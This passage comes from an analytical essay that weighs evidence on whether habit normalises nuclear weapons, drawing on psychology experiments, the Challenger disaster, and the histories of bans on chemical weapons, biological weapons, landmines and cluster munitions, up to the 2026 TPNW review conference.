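Fewer experiments deal with abolition itself. In a study published in 2022, the political scientists Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons surveyed about 1,200 Americans on the TPNW. Some respondents first read arguments against the treaty like those the US government had been making, or learned that other people opposed it. Both kinds of message could reduce support, but they did not turn the majority against the treaty.

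This finding gives some support to Hanson's view that official arguments help to keep nuclear weapons acceptable. It also suggests that these arguments have limited power, at least when people hear them once. But the study measured approval, as an ordinary poll does, and provides little evidence of political will.

In January 2023, Paul Ingram, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, surveyed 3,000 people in Britain and the United States to study how learning about nuclear winter affects attitudes. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would block sunlight, cool the planet and ruin harvests far from the war. Half of the participants saw graphics explaining these effects, and then everyone read fictional news reports of nuclear attacks in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Support for nuclear retaliation was 16 percent lower among the Americans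 who had seen the graphics than among those who had not, and 13 percent lower among the British.

Few respondents already knew much about nuclear winter, so the graphics gave most of them new information. That may be why the graphics worked better than many of the moral arguments in Sagan and Valentino's experiment, which people had probably heard before. The result supports the idea that some people tolerate nuclear weapons because they do not know what the weapons would do. But Ingram asked about retaliation during a war, not about possessing nuclear weapons.

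### Brief exposures and lasting routine

The normalisation argument is about people who have lived with nuclear weapons all their lives, but these experiments last from a few minutes to an evening. A film may fail to change opinions because two hours cannot undo forty years of habit. When a news article makes people more willing to use the bomb, the result shows how they respond to a new situation but reveals little about the effect of lifelong routine. Researchers cannot compare people who are used to nuclear weapons with people who are not, because hardly anyone is unused to them.

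Researchers could still test a smaller version of the claim. For a year, they could send one randomly chosen group regular news that describes new warheads and missiles as ordinary maintenance, and send another group the same facts presented as a choice governments could reverse. At the end, they could offer everyone a chance to write to a legislator or give part of their payment to a disarmament group. Psychologists have shown in other fields that repetition can change what people regard as normal or acceptable. Nuclear researchers have seldom measured what people then do, and the 1983 study of calls and letters is one of the few attempts to do so.

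## What research on other dangers shows

Researchers who study other dangers can compare people who are used to something with people who are not, which is impossible for nuclear weapons. For example, they can compare a town that has a nuclear power station with a neighbouring town that has none, or describe the same practice to some people as old and to others as new. Such comparisons test the second link of the normalisation argument, that routine weakens concern. People may come to see a familiar danger as less wrong or less likely, or may just stop remarking on it, and the evidence is better for some of these effects than for others.

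### From common to normal

In everyday speech, "normal" can mean usual or acceptable. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe tested whether people separate the two meanings. They asked 92 people online about 20 topics, such as watching television. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and a third said how much was normal. For 14 of the 20 topics, the "normal" amount fell between the average and the ideal.

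| Subject | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| International conflicts in a decade | 19.3 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Students who cheat in an exam | 34.6% | 3.5% | 16.0% |
| Middle school students who suffer bullying | 27.6% | 2.3% | 27.3% |

People thought the world had about 19 international conflicts in an average decade but regarded only about five as normal. This is encouraging for abolitionists, because it shows that people can know something bad is common without thinking it normal. The answers about bullying are less encouraging, because people called the usual rate normal even though their ideal was close to zero. Bear and Knobe concluded that some further factor must be involved, and their results cannot be used to predict which pattern nuclear weapons would follow.

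In a later experiment, Bear and Knobe showed people 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool in different lengths, each with a grade for how well it worked. Both the average length and the best length influenced what people chose as a normal length. This shows that ideas about what is good help shape ideas about what is normal. The normalisation argument depends on the reverse effect, that things which seem normal come to seem acceptable. Bear and Knobe did not test that, though they cite suggestive research in which children who heard that members of a group always eat orange berries concluded that it would be wrong for a member to eat another kind.

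### Why age helps

Other psychologists have tested that reverse step in adults. The University of Arkansas' *Longer is Better* describes five experiments by Scott Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall. People gave higher ratings to a degree requirement, acupuncture, a painting, a tree and a piece of chocolate when they believed these things had been around for longer. Everyone tasted the same chocolate, but half were told the brand had been on sale for 3 years and half were told 73. The second group liked it more, and nobody mentioned its age when explaining their rating. Acceptance of nuclear weapons out of habit might work in the same way, with people giving reasons for keeping them without noticing that the age of the arsenals had influenced them. However, people already like chocolate, so the result may not apply to nuclear weapons.

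In an experiment published in 2009, Crandall, Eidelman and their colleagues described torture to some Americans as a long-standing practice of US soldiers, and to others as unique to the War on Terror. Those who read that it was an old practice viewed it more favourably, according to *Effectiveness framing and attitudes toward torture* (2013), a psychology researcher's blog post. *COVID-19 Vaccine Passport and International Traveling*, a paper on public support for travel passes, reports that they also thought torture more effective.

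That second result makes it harder to separate habit from judgement. A pollster would record "nuclear weapons must work because they have kept the peace for eighty years" as a reason, but it may be persuasive because the weapons have existed for so long. Claims about effectiveness also influence opinion independently. The blog post describes an experiment in which people viewed torture more favourably after reading that it had helped to find Osama bin Laden than after reading that it had not.

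*Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports two studies in which people who resist change favoured long-standing or widespread things, while people who welcome change rated the same things lower. In older data that the researchers reanalysed, the Americans who favoured a long-standing practice were the more Republican ones. If attitudes to nuclear weapons follow this pattern, eight decades of possession will have reassured some citizens and irritated others, and a poll average could hide both effects.

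There is less evidence on whether respect for long-standing arrangements discourages people from acting. Blanchar and Eidelman (2021), in *Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality*, found that people who tend to equate longevity with rightness also see inequality as more legitimate, and they linked this to psychological barriers against social change. The finding bears indirectly on the third link of the argument, from attitudes to mobilisation. But it is a correlation between traits, and a generally conservative outlook could produce all of them.

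### A higher standard for change

People may also make change harder even when they don't prefer what they have. *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo* (Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen, 2024) reports an experiment in which 137 students considered whether a degree should require 32 or 38 credit hours in the main subject. Some read that 32 was the existing rule and 38 the proposed change, others read the opposite, and a third group considered a new degree with no existing rule. The students rated how much justification each option needed, from 1 to 9.

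The students demanded more for an option that would change the existing rule (6.36) than for one that would keep it (5.34). The figure for the new degree was 5.56, close to that for keeping a rule, which suggests that the students were raising the standard for change rather than lowering it for the status quo. Yet on average they did not think the existing rule was better. Across seven samples, the gap between the standards for changing and keeping a rule was 0.69 standard deviations, fairly large for this kind of research.

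If the same is true of nuclear weapons, someone with no fondness for deterrence might still ask abolitionists how inspectors would catch every cheat, but never ask how deterrence would hold for another century. There is a sensible case for some asymmetry, because disarmament would be a huge step and a government that got it wrong might not have time to rearm. But the students in the experiment set a higher standard for the change even though it would not have affected them.

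Drug laws are a closer parallel, because they permit some dangerous drugs and forbid others, much as the NPT permits some states to have nuclear weapons and forbids the rest. Hamrak and Simonovits (2026), in *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA*, used survey data from 5,053 people to compare support for legalising real drugs with support for legalising invented drugs that had the same properties. Support was about 39 points higher for a typical legal drug than for its invented equivalent, and about 13 points lower for a typical illegal drug. Some of this gap may be reasonable, since people have long experience of alcohol and may doubt that a ban would work.

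Hamrak and Simonovits also gave some randomly chosen people information about the harm that drugs do. This reduced the advantage of legal drugs by about 18 points, or nearly half. The result supports Hanson's expectation that a normalised danger will lose acceptance when people learn about its effects, and it resembles the effect of showing Britons and Americans graphics about nuclear winter. It also suggests a limit to what information can do, because legal drugs kept more than half of their advantage.

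### Hearing about the same wrong again

Baruch's 1946 theory was about repetition, and psychologists have since measured how repetition affects moral judgement. Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, reported seven experiments with 3,301 people. Participants thought a misdeed less unethical, and less deserving of punishment, if they had already read the same description of it.

These sessions were short, with only minutes between readings. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron tested the effect of repetition in daily life. For 15 days they sent news headlines to the phones of 607 people in the United States. Some headlines were false reports of corporate wrongdoing, which arrived either once or every day. On the sixteenth day, people rated these reports alongside new ones. On a scale from 0 to 100 for unethicality,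 they gave the wrongdoing in repeated reports an average of 79.4 and that in new reports 80.9. They also felt less angry about the repeated reports, which statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the difference, and were more inclined to believe them. A warning that people hear often may therefore become more credible but less upsetting.

The effect was about half as large as in the laboratory, and each further reading added less to it. In the curve that Pillai and colleagues fitted, n readings lower the rating by 0.80 × ln(n) compared with a single reading, so sixteen readings lower it by about 2.2 points. Nobody knows whether the curve holds indefinitely. If it did, reading about the same wrong every day for 81 years, some 29,600 times, would lower the rating by about 8 points, from roughly 81 to 73. On this evidence, repetition weakens condemnation but does not come close to making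 a serious wrong seem acceptable.

Repetition can also increase condemnation, because a reader who sees many different people pass on a story may infer that the misdeed is notorious. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, studied both tendencies in five experiments with 3,939 people. The dulling of feelings usually had the stronger effect. In one experiment, described in the paper's online supplement, different social media users appeared to share the same reports, and people still judged repeated misdeeds less harshly than unrepeated ones (72.6 compared with 75.7). When Brady and Effron told participants that each repeated story had drawn more than a million negative reactions, repetition no longer softened their judgement, although it still dulled their feelings.

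This suggests that campaigners may achieve more by showing how many people object than by repeating what they object to. Asking people to judge by reason instead of emotion may also guard against the effect, which disappeared in Effron's original experiments when people were told to do this.

These experiments do not cover the loss of immediacy that Boyer described. Repetition might explain why a campaigner's tenth leaflet moves people less than the first, but it can't explain why people who receive no leaflets are calm.

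### Living next to a nuclear power station

Field studies come closer to the nuclear case than experiments do because they examine real dangers that last for decades, but they lack the random assignment that makes experiments convincing. In *Risk Perception and Technological Development at a Societal Level*, Lima, Barnett and Vala (2005) compared countries and found that people tended to see less risk in technologies that were more widespread where they lived. Habituation would produce this pattern, but so would two other processes. A country whose citizens fear a technology may adopt less of it, and a country that uses a technology widely may have learned to run it more safely, so its citizens would be right to worry less.

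For *From the familiar to the extraordinary*, Parkhill, Pidgeon and colleagues (2010) interviewed residents near two English nuclear power stations, Bradwell in Essex and Oldbury in Gloucestershire. Most of the time, residents treated the station as an ordinary part of the place. But something in their own lives or in the news could make it seem strange and threatening again, and some then felt anxious. Familiarity had kept the danger in the background without removing it, much as Fiske found with Americans and nuclear war.

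People who live near a nuclear power station may be calm for reasons other than habituation. Those who fear the station can leave or decline to move there, so the residents are partly a self-selected group. Some work at the station or have relatives who do. Residents may also learn, correctly, that an accident is unlikely. The first explanation applies poorly to nuclear war, because nobody can move away from it and the public did not choose to live with the arsenals. To that extent, the calm of ordinary citizens is better evidence of normalisation than the calm of people in Bradwell.

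Residents of Portugal's coast face visible erosion and flooding. Luís and colleagues (2016) argued in *Is it all about awareness?* that people there may know about the risk and still treat it as a normal part of coastal life. If so, telling them about it again will do little, and the same may be true of people who are resigned to nuclear weapons.

### Weather that people stop mentioning

The best field evidence that people stop noticing a change comes from research on climate change. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States. People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and season, but they posted less about those temperatures if they came back year after year. They seemed to judge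 what was normal by the weather they had experienced between two and eight years earlier, so a historically extreme temperature could become unremarkable within a decade.

Moore and colleagues then measured the mood of the posts. Extreme temperatures still made people's language more negative after they had stopped mentioning the heat or cold, so their silence did not mean they had grown comfortable with it. Silence about nuclear weapons could hide discomfort in the same way, although weather affects people's bodies every day and a missile in its silo does not.

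*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu et al., 2025) reports experiments on how to make gradual change noticeable again. Some people saw a graph of slowly rising temperatures, and others saw a record of whether a lake had frozen each winter. Both reflected equivalent warming. People who saw the lake record judged the impact of climate change to be 0.40 standard deviations greater, apparently because the record gave the impression of a sudden shift.

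Nuclear policy also has abrupt changes of this kind. The number of usable warheads rises by about 1 percent a year, but New START expired on a single day. Its expiry did not set off protests on the scale of the 1980s. Liu and colleagues measured perceived impact and did not test whether people were willing to act.

### How engineers got used to a fault

Experts with good reason to be careful can also grow used to a danger. The best-known account is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) by the sociologist Diane Vaughan (not the Vaughan who studied students' collages of a disarmed world). It reconstructs how NASA came to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986 with a fault that its engineers had known about for years. The shuttle broke apart just over a minute into the flight, killing all seven astronauts.

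The fault was in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Diane Vaughan's explanation proceeds in steps:

1. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded a ring. The design did not allow for any erosion.
2. They studied the damage, concluded that there was enough of a safety margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable.
3. The next flights returned safely, which seemed to confirm their analysis.
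4. When damage appeared again, sometimes worse, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

She called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, each decision followed the rules and looked reasonable in the light of the one before. Managers did not knowingly risk lives to keep to a schedule, as the popular story has it. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather might stop the rings from sealing. Their data were incomplete, and their managers withdrew the company's objection. In effect, the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe to fly, when the original standard would have required proof that it was safe. The students in the credit-hours experiment had shifted the burden of proof in the same direction.

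This bears on the possibility that normalisation works mainly inside governments, because nuclear organisations also have faults that have not yet led to disaster. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system signalled incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A commander can take this as proof that human judgement makes the system safe, or as a warning that the system could have failed if one person had judged differently. An organisation that always chooses the first reading reasons as NASA did about the O-rings.

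However, Diane Vaughan was explaining a disaster that had already happened. Many organisations tolerate small faults for decades without an accident, and sociologists rarely write about them, so the case cannot show how often such tolerance is a mistake. NASA also had better evidence than nuclear commanders do. It recovered the boosters after nearly every flight and could inspect the damaged O-rings, but nobody can measure how close a government came to attacking before it decided against it.

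### What 81 quiet years can tell anyone

The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger*'s last flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of risk. Even if the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights was 0.99²⁴, or about 79 percent. A perfect record was likely under all of these estimates, so it could not show which was right.

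The same calculation applies to the period from 1945 to 2026. If the risk of nuclear war is r every year and each year is independent of the others, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war is (1 − r)⁸¹.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 1.6% |

The years without nuclear war are good evidence against a yearly risk as high as 5 percent, because the world would have needed extraordinary luck to get through them, but they do little to distinguish a risk of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long is 0.44 at the higher risk and 0.92 at the lower. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should therefore now favour the lower one by about two to one, which still gives the higher one roughly a one-in-three chance of being right. At a yearly risk of 1 percent,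 nuclear war within the next century is more likely than not.

People have therefore been right to lose some of their fear since 1945, and critics of normalisation should not count all of that loss as numbness. But it would be a mistake to be confident that the danger has gone. The arithmetic is also too simple, since the risk was surely greater during the Cuban missile crisis than in a typical year of the 1990s, and a long calm under one set of leaders and weapons is weak evidence about the next set.

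Residents near a power station can learn about its risks much faster. The world's more than 400 power reactors together accumulate 81 years of operation in under three months, and an accident at one teaches people about the risks at the others. People judging the risk of nuclear war have only one world to observe. False alarms and accidents with warheads could add to the evidence, as the eroded O-rings could have done for the shuttle, but governments keep many of the records secret. Most citizens can judge the danger only by the absence of such a war, which is the kind of evidence that misled NASA.

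## What happened to other weapons

Armies routinely laid anti-personnel landmines for most of the twentieth century. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban, and 122 of them did. Long acceptance therefore does not necessarily protect a weapon from being banned.

Governments have banned chemical weapons, biological weapons and cluster munitions. These weapons differed in how ordinary they had become and how much soldiers valued them, so their histories can help show whether nuclear weapons survive because people are used to them or because governments think they need them.

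### Poison gas

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price asked why people single out gas when other weapons are just as horrible. Price did not accept that gas is uniquely cruel. In the First World War, about 2 percent of American gas casualties died, compared with roughly a quarter of soldiers injured by other weapons. Price traced the stigma to a series of events, some of them accidental:

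1. At The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to fire shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Such shells hardly existed, so the promise cost little.
2. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and all the main armies were soon using gas. It killed or injured more than a million people. German officials argued that they had kept their promise, because the chlorine came from cylinders and not from shells.
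3. After the war, American chemical companies wanted tariffs and the army's gas specialists wanted a budget. Both exaggerated what gas could do to cities, which made the public more afraid of it.
4. In 1925 governments agreed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas in war but allowed them to keep it. Many reserved the right to retaliate in kind.
5. In the Second World War, neither side used gas on Europe's battlefields, although both had large stocks. Their restraint set a precedent.

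Four years of mass use did not make gas permanently acceptable. But people had never fully accepted it, because the first prohibition came before the weapon, so gas is weaker evidence than landmines that campaigners can overturn long acceptance of a weapon.

Fear of retaliation might explain the restraint in Europe just as well. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who could not retaliate in kind. Price argues that governments treated the ban as a rule of conduct between "civilised" states, and felt less bound by it when fighting people they considered inferior. Either explanation fits the pattern. Gas was also an awkward weapon, since it depended on the wind, slowed the army that used it and did much less harm to troops with masks.

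Banning possession took another 68 years. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 required its members to destroy their stocks under international inspection, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles. This is probably the best precedent abolitionists have, because the two largest owners, the United States and Russia, gave up a whole class of weapon and let inspectors watch, though both still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

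Syria broke the ban on chemical weapons. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people. Syria then joined the convention under threat of American air strikes and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that government forces had kept using chlorine and sarin. The government always denied this, which suggests that it did not expect anyone to accept gas as a normal weapon. But denial was easy, and the stigma did not protect the people under attack.

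### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. No mass movement had demanded this. *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), by the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker, describes narrower pressures. Congress had begun asking questions after a 1968 nerve gas test, when thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson lobbied officials. Nixon also wanted to deflect criticism of the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

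An official review gave Nixon military reasons as well. Germs act slowly and unpredictably, so commanders could not rely on them. They were also cheap, and American development might encourage poorer countries to copy a weapon that could threaten the United States. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." He could give up biological weapons easily because he was keeping nuclear weapons.

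The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and banned possession as well as use, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992. American security did not suffer much, because the United States still had its nuclear deterrent. Cheating on that scale after nuclear abolition would be far more dangerous, so governments have a reason other than habit to be cautious.

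Like South Africa's secret disarmament, the case shows that a government can renounce a weapon without mass mobilisation. Leaders in both countries had concluded that the weapons were not worth keeping.

### How campaigners won the landmine ban

Landmines had been standard military equipment for decades when six charities founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. UN talks on mines required unanimity, so the heaviest users could block a ban. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, planned to leave those talks. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada worked with the campaigners and a group of small and medium-sized states that already wanted a complete ban. The United States, China and Russia never joined the resulting treaty.

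This history counts heavily against a strong form of the normalisation argument. Armies had used mines for generations, yet the campaign to ban them won a treaty in only five years, without mass protests like those of 1983. Treaty members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

A weaker form of the argument could still be true. Much of the campaigners' work was to make mines shocking, by publicising people who had lost limbs while farming or fetching water, so the acceptance of mines as normal may have been the first obstacle they removed. Mines injure people every day, which gave the campaigners an advantage that opponents of nuclear weapons lack. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives 6,929 casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance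 in 2025, about 84 percent of them civilians. Most victims of nuclear weapons suffered decades ago, in two Japanese cities or near test sites.

Campaigners also disputed the military case for mines. A 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross found that anti-personnel mines had not decided the outcome of any of the 26 conflicts it examined. Serving and retired officers endorsed the study. Since the campaign made mines seem both crueller and less useful, its success cannot show which message persuaded governments.

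The mine ban influenced some countries that stayed outside it. President Bill Clinton had supported a ban early on, but the United States did not join, arguing that it needed mines in Korea. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States still made no new mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States also gave more money than any other country to clear mines.

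Cluster munitions followed the same course. These are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and go on killing people for years. Norway opened talks outside the UN in February 2007, and governments agreed a treaty in May 2008. Britain joined, although it had used the weapons in Iraq only five years earlier. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that members have destroyed 179 million bomblets and that no member is confirmed to have used cluster munitions since joining. All 18 countries that still make them, or reserve the right to, are outside the treaty.

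### Why six withdrawals followed

Lithuania, which had never owned cluster munitions, became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. Its parliament had approved the decision by 103 votes to 1, according to Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions*. In its notice of withdrawal, which the United Nations circulated as *Lithuania* (2024), Lithuania said it had hoped that its neighbours would follow its example, but Russia had stayed out and was using the weapons widely in Ukraine. Lithuania said it now wanted "a full spectrum of defensive tools" and that newer designs left fewer unexploded bomblets.

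That same month, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine treaty too. They cited the growing military threat to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus, and the need for "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025). Finland also decided to leave. Each of the five withdrawals took effect six months after the country submitted its notice, and Human Rights Watch (2025) lists the submission dates.

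| Country | Notice of withdrawal from the landmine treaty | Took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Finland had joined the treaty only in 2012, and its parliament voted to leave by 157 to 18. *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb* said that the country faced no immediate military threat but had a long border with Russia and had seen how Russia wages war. Finland had a reason to act before any war began, because the treaty does not let a country already at war complete a withdrawal. Ukraine, which is at war, instead announced that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow this.

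The withdrawals resemble the change in German opinion after 2022. People and governments that had rejected a weapon in safer times wanted it back once a neighbour frightened them. Habit is a poor explanation, since Finland had gone years without mines. The governments gave military reasons, and geography supports them, since all five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus.

But the threat was not the only factor. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, which still has 162 members. The stigma also affected how the departing governments behaved. Stubb promised that Finland would keep its mines in storage in peacetime, and Lithuania described its future cluster munitions as safer than older ones. Governments do not usually give such assurances about ordinary artillery. At least 47 countries condemned Lithuania's decision on cluster munitions, according to Human Rights Watch.

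Mines may now become ordinary again. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture them. Abramson reports that in December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted geographical limits on American forces' use of them. If more countries leave the mine ban treaty without facing a nearby threat, that would be better evidence that the first withdrawals had changed what governments consider normal.

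### Stigmatising the bomb

Supporters of the TPNW copied the strategy of the landmine campaign. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what nuclear explosions would do to people, harvests and hospitals. At the last conference, Austria pledged to help "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons, and more than 120 states later endorsed the pledge. Most arms control starts with the states that own the weapons, whereas this plan started with stigma and prohibition and left those states until last.

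Stigmatisation is a deliberate effort to make a weapon, and those who hold it, seem illegitimate. According to the theory, a legal ban makes nuclear weapons look more like nerve gas than like a mark of a great power. Citizens, banks and allies would then become reluctant to be associated with them. Their owners' reputations would increasingly suffer, and leaders who want to disarm would find it easier to make their case. The theory reverses each step of the normalisation argument, and both can fail at any step.

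*Stigma Management in International Relations* (2014), by the political scientist Rebecca Adler-Nissen, explains one way shaming can fail. The targeted state may accept the judgement and change, but it may also reject the judgement or take pride in it. Shame works best when it comes from people whose approval the target wants. The nuclear powers have allies and voters who approve of their weapons, so they can treat the TPNW's supporters as the ones departing from the norm.

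By the end of November 2026, the nuclear weapon ban treaty had 75 members and another 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026), which carries a UN report. Together they are just over half the world's states. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in the treaty. Its director, Melissa Parke, notes in *The Nuclear Weapon Ban Treaty in a fracturing global landscape* that the supporters include five of the ten most populous countries. The other five all have nuclear weapons.

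There are some signs that the treaty influenced investors. In January 2018, six months after governments adopted it, the large Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons, citing changes in society at home and abroad. But Norway's state pension fund had begun excluding such companies more than a decade earlier, so funds did not need the treaty to do this. Companies that build nuclear missiles get their income from government contracts, which do not depend on who owns their shares.

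Early signs of interest in the TPNW among allies of the United States have faded. Germany and Norway observed the first two meetings of the treaty's members, in 2022 and 2023, but stayed away from the third in March 2025. In Japan, some politicians want to relax the long-standing policy of never making, owning or admitting nuclear weapons, so that American ones could enter the country. Akira Kawasaki (2026), a Japanese campaigner who writes a disarmament newsletter, regards this debate as part of the international trend that the treaty's members condemn.

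### The first Review Conference

The treaty's members met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 to review its first five years. South Africa presided, and its ambassador, Xolisa Mabhongo, told delegates that the idea of keeping nuclear weapons for ever without anyone using them "defies credibility". This argument against nuclear eternity relies on small yearly risks adding up.

Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) that the members adopted a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies". Kawasaki adds that they listed several alarming developments, including talk that normalises nuclear proliferation. Proliferation means the spread of the weapons, usually to new countries, so the phrase covers less than the normalisation of possession. Elsewhere in the declaration, the members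 condemned existing arsenals and their modernisation.

They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help people harmed by nuclear explosions and tests. If Hanson is right that governments made the weapons seem normal partly by keeping their victims out of view, the mechanism could also weaken acceptance of the weapons. But even these governments, which reject nuclear weapons, had more trouble agreeing on who would pay. They put off creating a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

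### Critics of the ban and their opponents

Critics say the treaty has not removed a single warhead. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and the number of usable warheads worldwide has kept growing. Critics also say the treaty ignores why states want nuclear weapons. A government that fears a nuclear-armed neighbour would lose its protection by joining and get nothing in its place. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty strengthen this point, because frightened governments abandoned a ban on a much less important weapon.

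Another objection is that stigma may put pressure mainly on democracies, because campaigners can march, lobby and publish freely in London or Paris but can hardly do so in Pyongyang. If stigma works only on democracies, it could lead them to disarm first, as Buruma feared.

Supporters reply that the critics consider only some countries' security. A nuclear war could ruin harvests on continents that had no part in it, so the members describe the weapons as a threat to "the security of every state". Peter Hooton, a former Australian diplomat, also rejects the claim that the TPNW undermines the NPT. He argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear Weapons* that nobody can undermine a disarmament process that does not exist, and that the nuclear powers will never all agree that the time is right to disarm.

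Hooton also takes the nuclear powers' hostility as a sign that the treaty worries them. The memo the United States sent its NATO allies in 2016 gives this some support. But supporters could also point to indifference or friendliness as progress, and then no reaction would count as failure.

A better defence of the treaty is that it is still new. It has been in force for less than six years, while the ban on possessing chemical weapons came 68 years after the ban on using them. That no nuclear-armed state has joined yet is therefore weak evidence that the strategy will never work. But supporters still have to explain why nuclear powers would eventually yield. Unlike the owners of chemical weapons, who could fall back on nuclear ones, they have no stronger weapon to rely on.

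### Air defences and autonomous weapons

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss describe how autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, can be normalised before most people notice a danger. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018), they argue that standards of acceptable conduct come from what armed forces do as well as from what diplomats negotiate. In their account, if armies design, test and use a weapon in a certain way for long enough, that way comes to seem appropriate.

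The main example is air defence. A missile skimming over the sea may leave a ship's crew only seconds to respond, so since the 1970s and 1980s navies and armies have used systems that can detect, track and fire automatically. A person supervises and can usually intervene, but may have little time and little information beyond what the computer displays. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. In the British case, the system had classified a returning jet as an incoming missile, and the crew had to decide quickly whether to trust that classification.

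Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva in 2014. Many agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over attacks, but armed forces had for decades treated a few seconds of supervision as enough. Several governments cited existing air defences as legitimate systems that new rules should not restrict. Bode and Huelss conclude that everyday practice had set a low standard of control before anyone negotiated a treaty.

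The sequence is well documented, but usefulness could also explain it. A crew that waited for a careful human decision might die, so governments have a strong reason to protect these systems, whether old or new. The claim about habit would be more convincing if governments also accepted minimal human control where there was plenty of time to decide. The argument is also about officers and diplomats, and would hold even if the public had accepted nothing.

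In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had made them standard equipment. This fits the idea that a weapon is easier to ban before it becomes routine. However, armies gave up little, because they kept the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide bombs.

### Habit or usefulness?

The table compares the cases on the same points. The entries on military value are judgements, and soldiers still disagree about some of them.

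| Weapon | How routine before the ban | Military value | Main campaigners | Time to a ban | Has the ban held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Mass use in 1915–18, then mostly in storage | Limited against troops with masks | Diplomats and the Red Cross | 10 years from Ypres for use, 78 for possession | Mostly, but not in Syria |
| Biological | Secret programmes, little use | Low for nuclear powers | Scientists and members of Congress | Under 3 years from Nixon's announcement | The Soviet Union cheated |
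| Landmines | Standard for decades | Some, mainly on long land borders | Charities, the Red Cross and Canada | 5 years from the campaign's founding | Five members left, and Ukraine uses mines |
| Cluster munitions | Standard for decades | Some, against spread-out forces | Charities and Norway | 15 months of talks | One member left |
| Nuclear | Routine possession, no use in war since 1945 | Essential, according to their owners | ICAN, Austria, Mexico and others | 72 years from Hiroshima | No owner has joined |

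Military value is a better predictor of which weapons governments give up than routine acceptance is. Governments banned the weapons they could do without, and the countries that expected to need mines or cluster munitions mostly stayed out of the treaties or later left. If routine acceptance were the main barrier, mines and cluster munitions should have been much harder to ban than germ weapons, but all three bans came quickly once governments began working on them.

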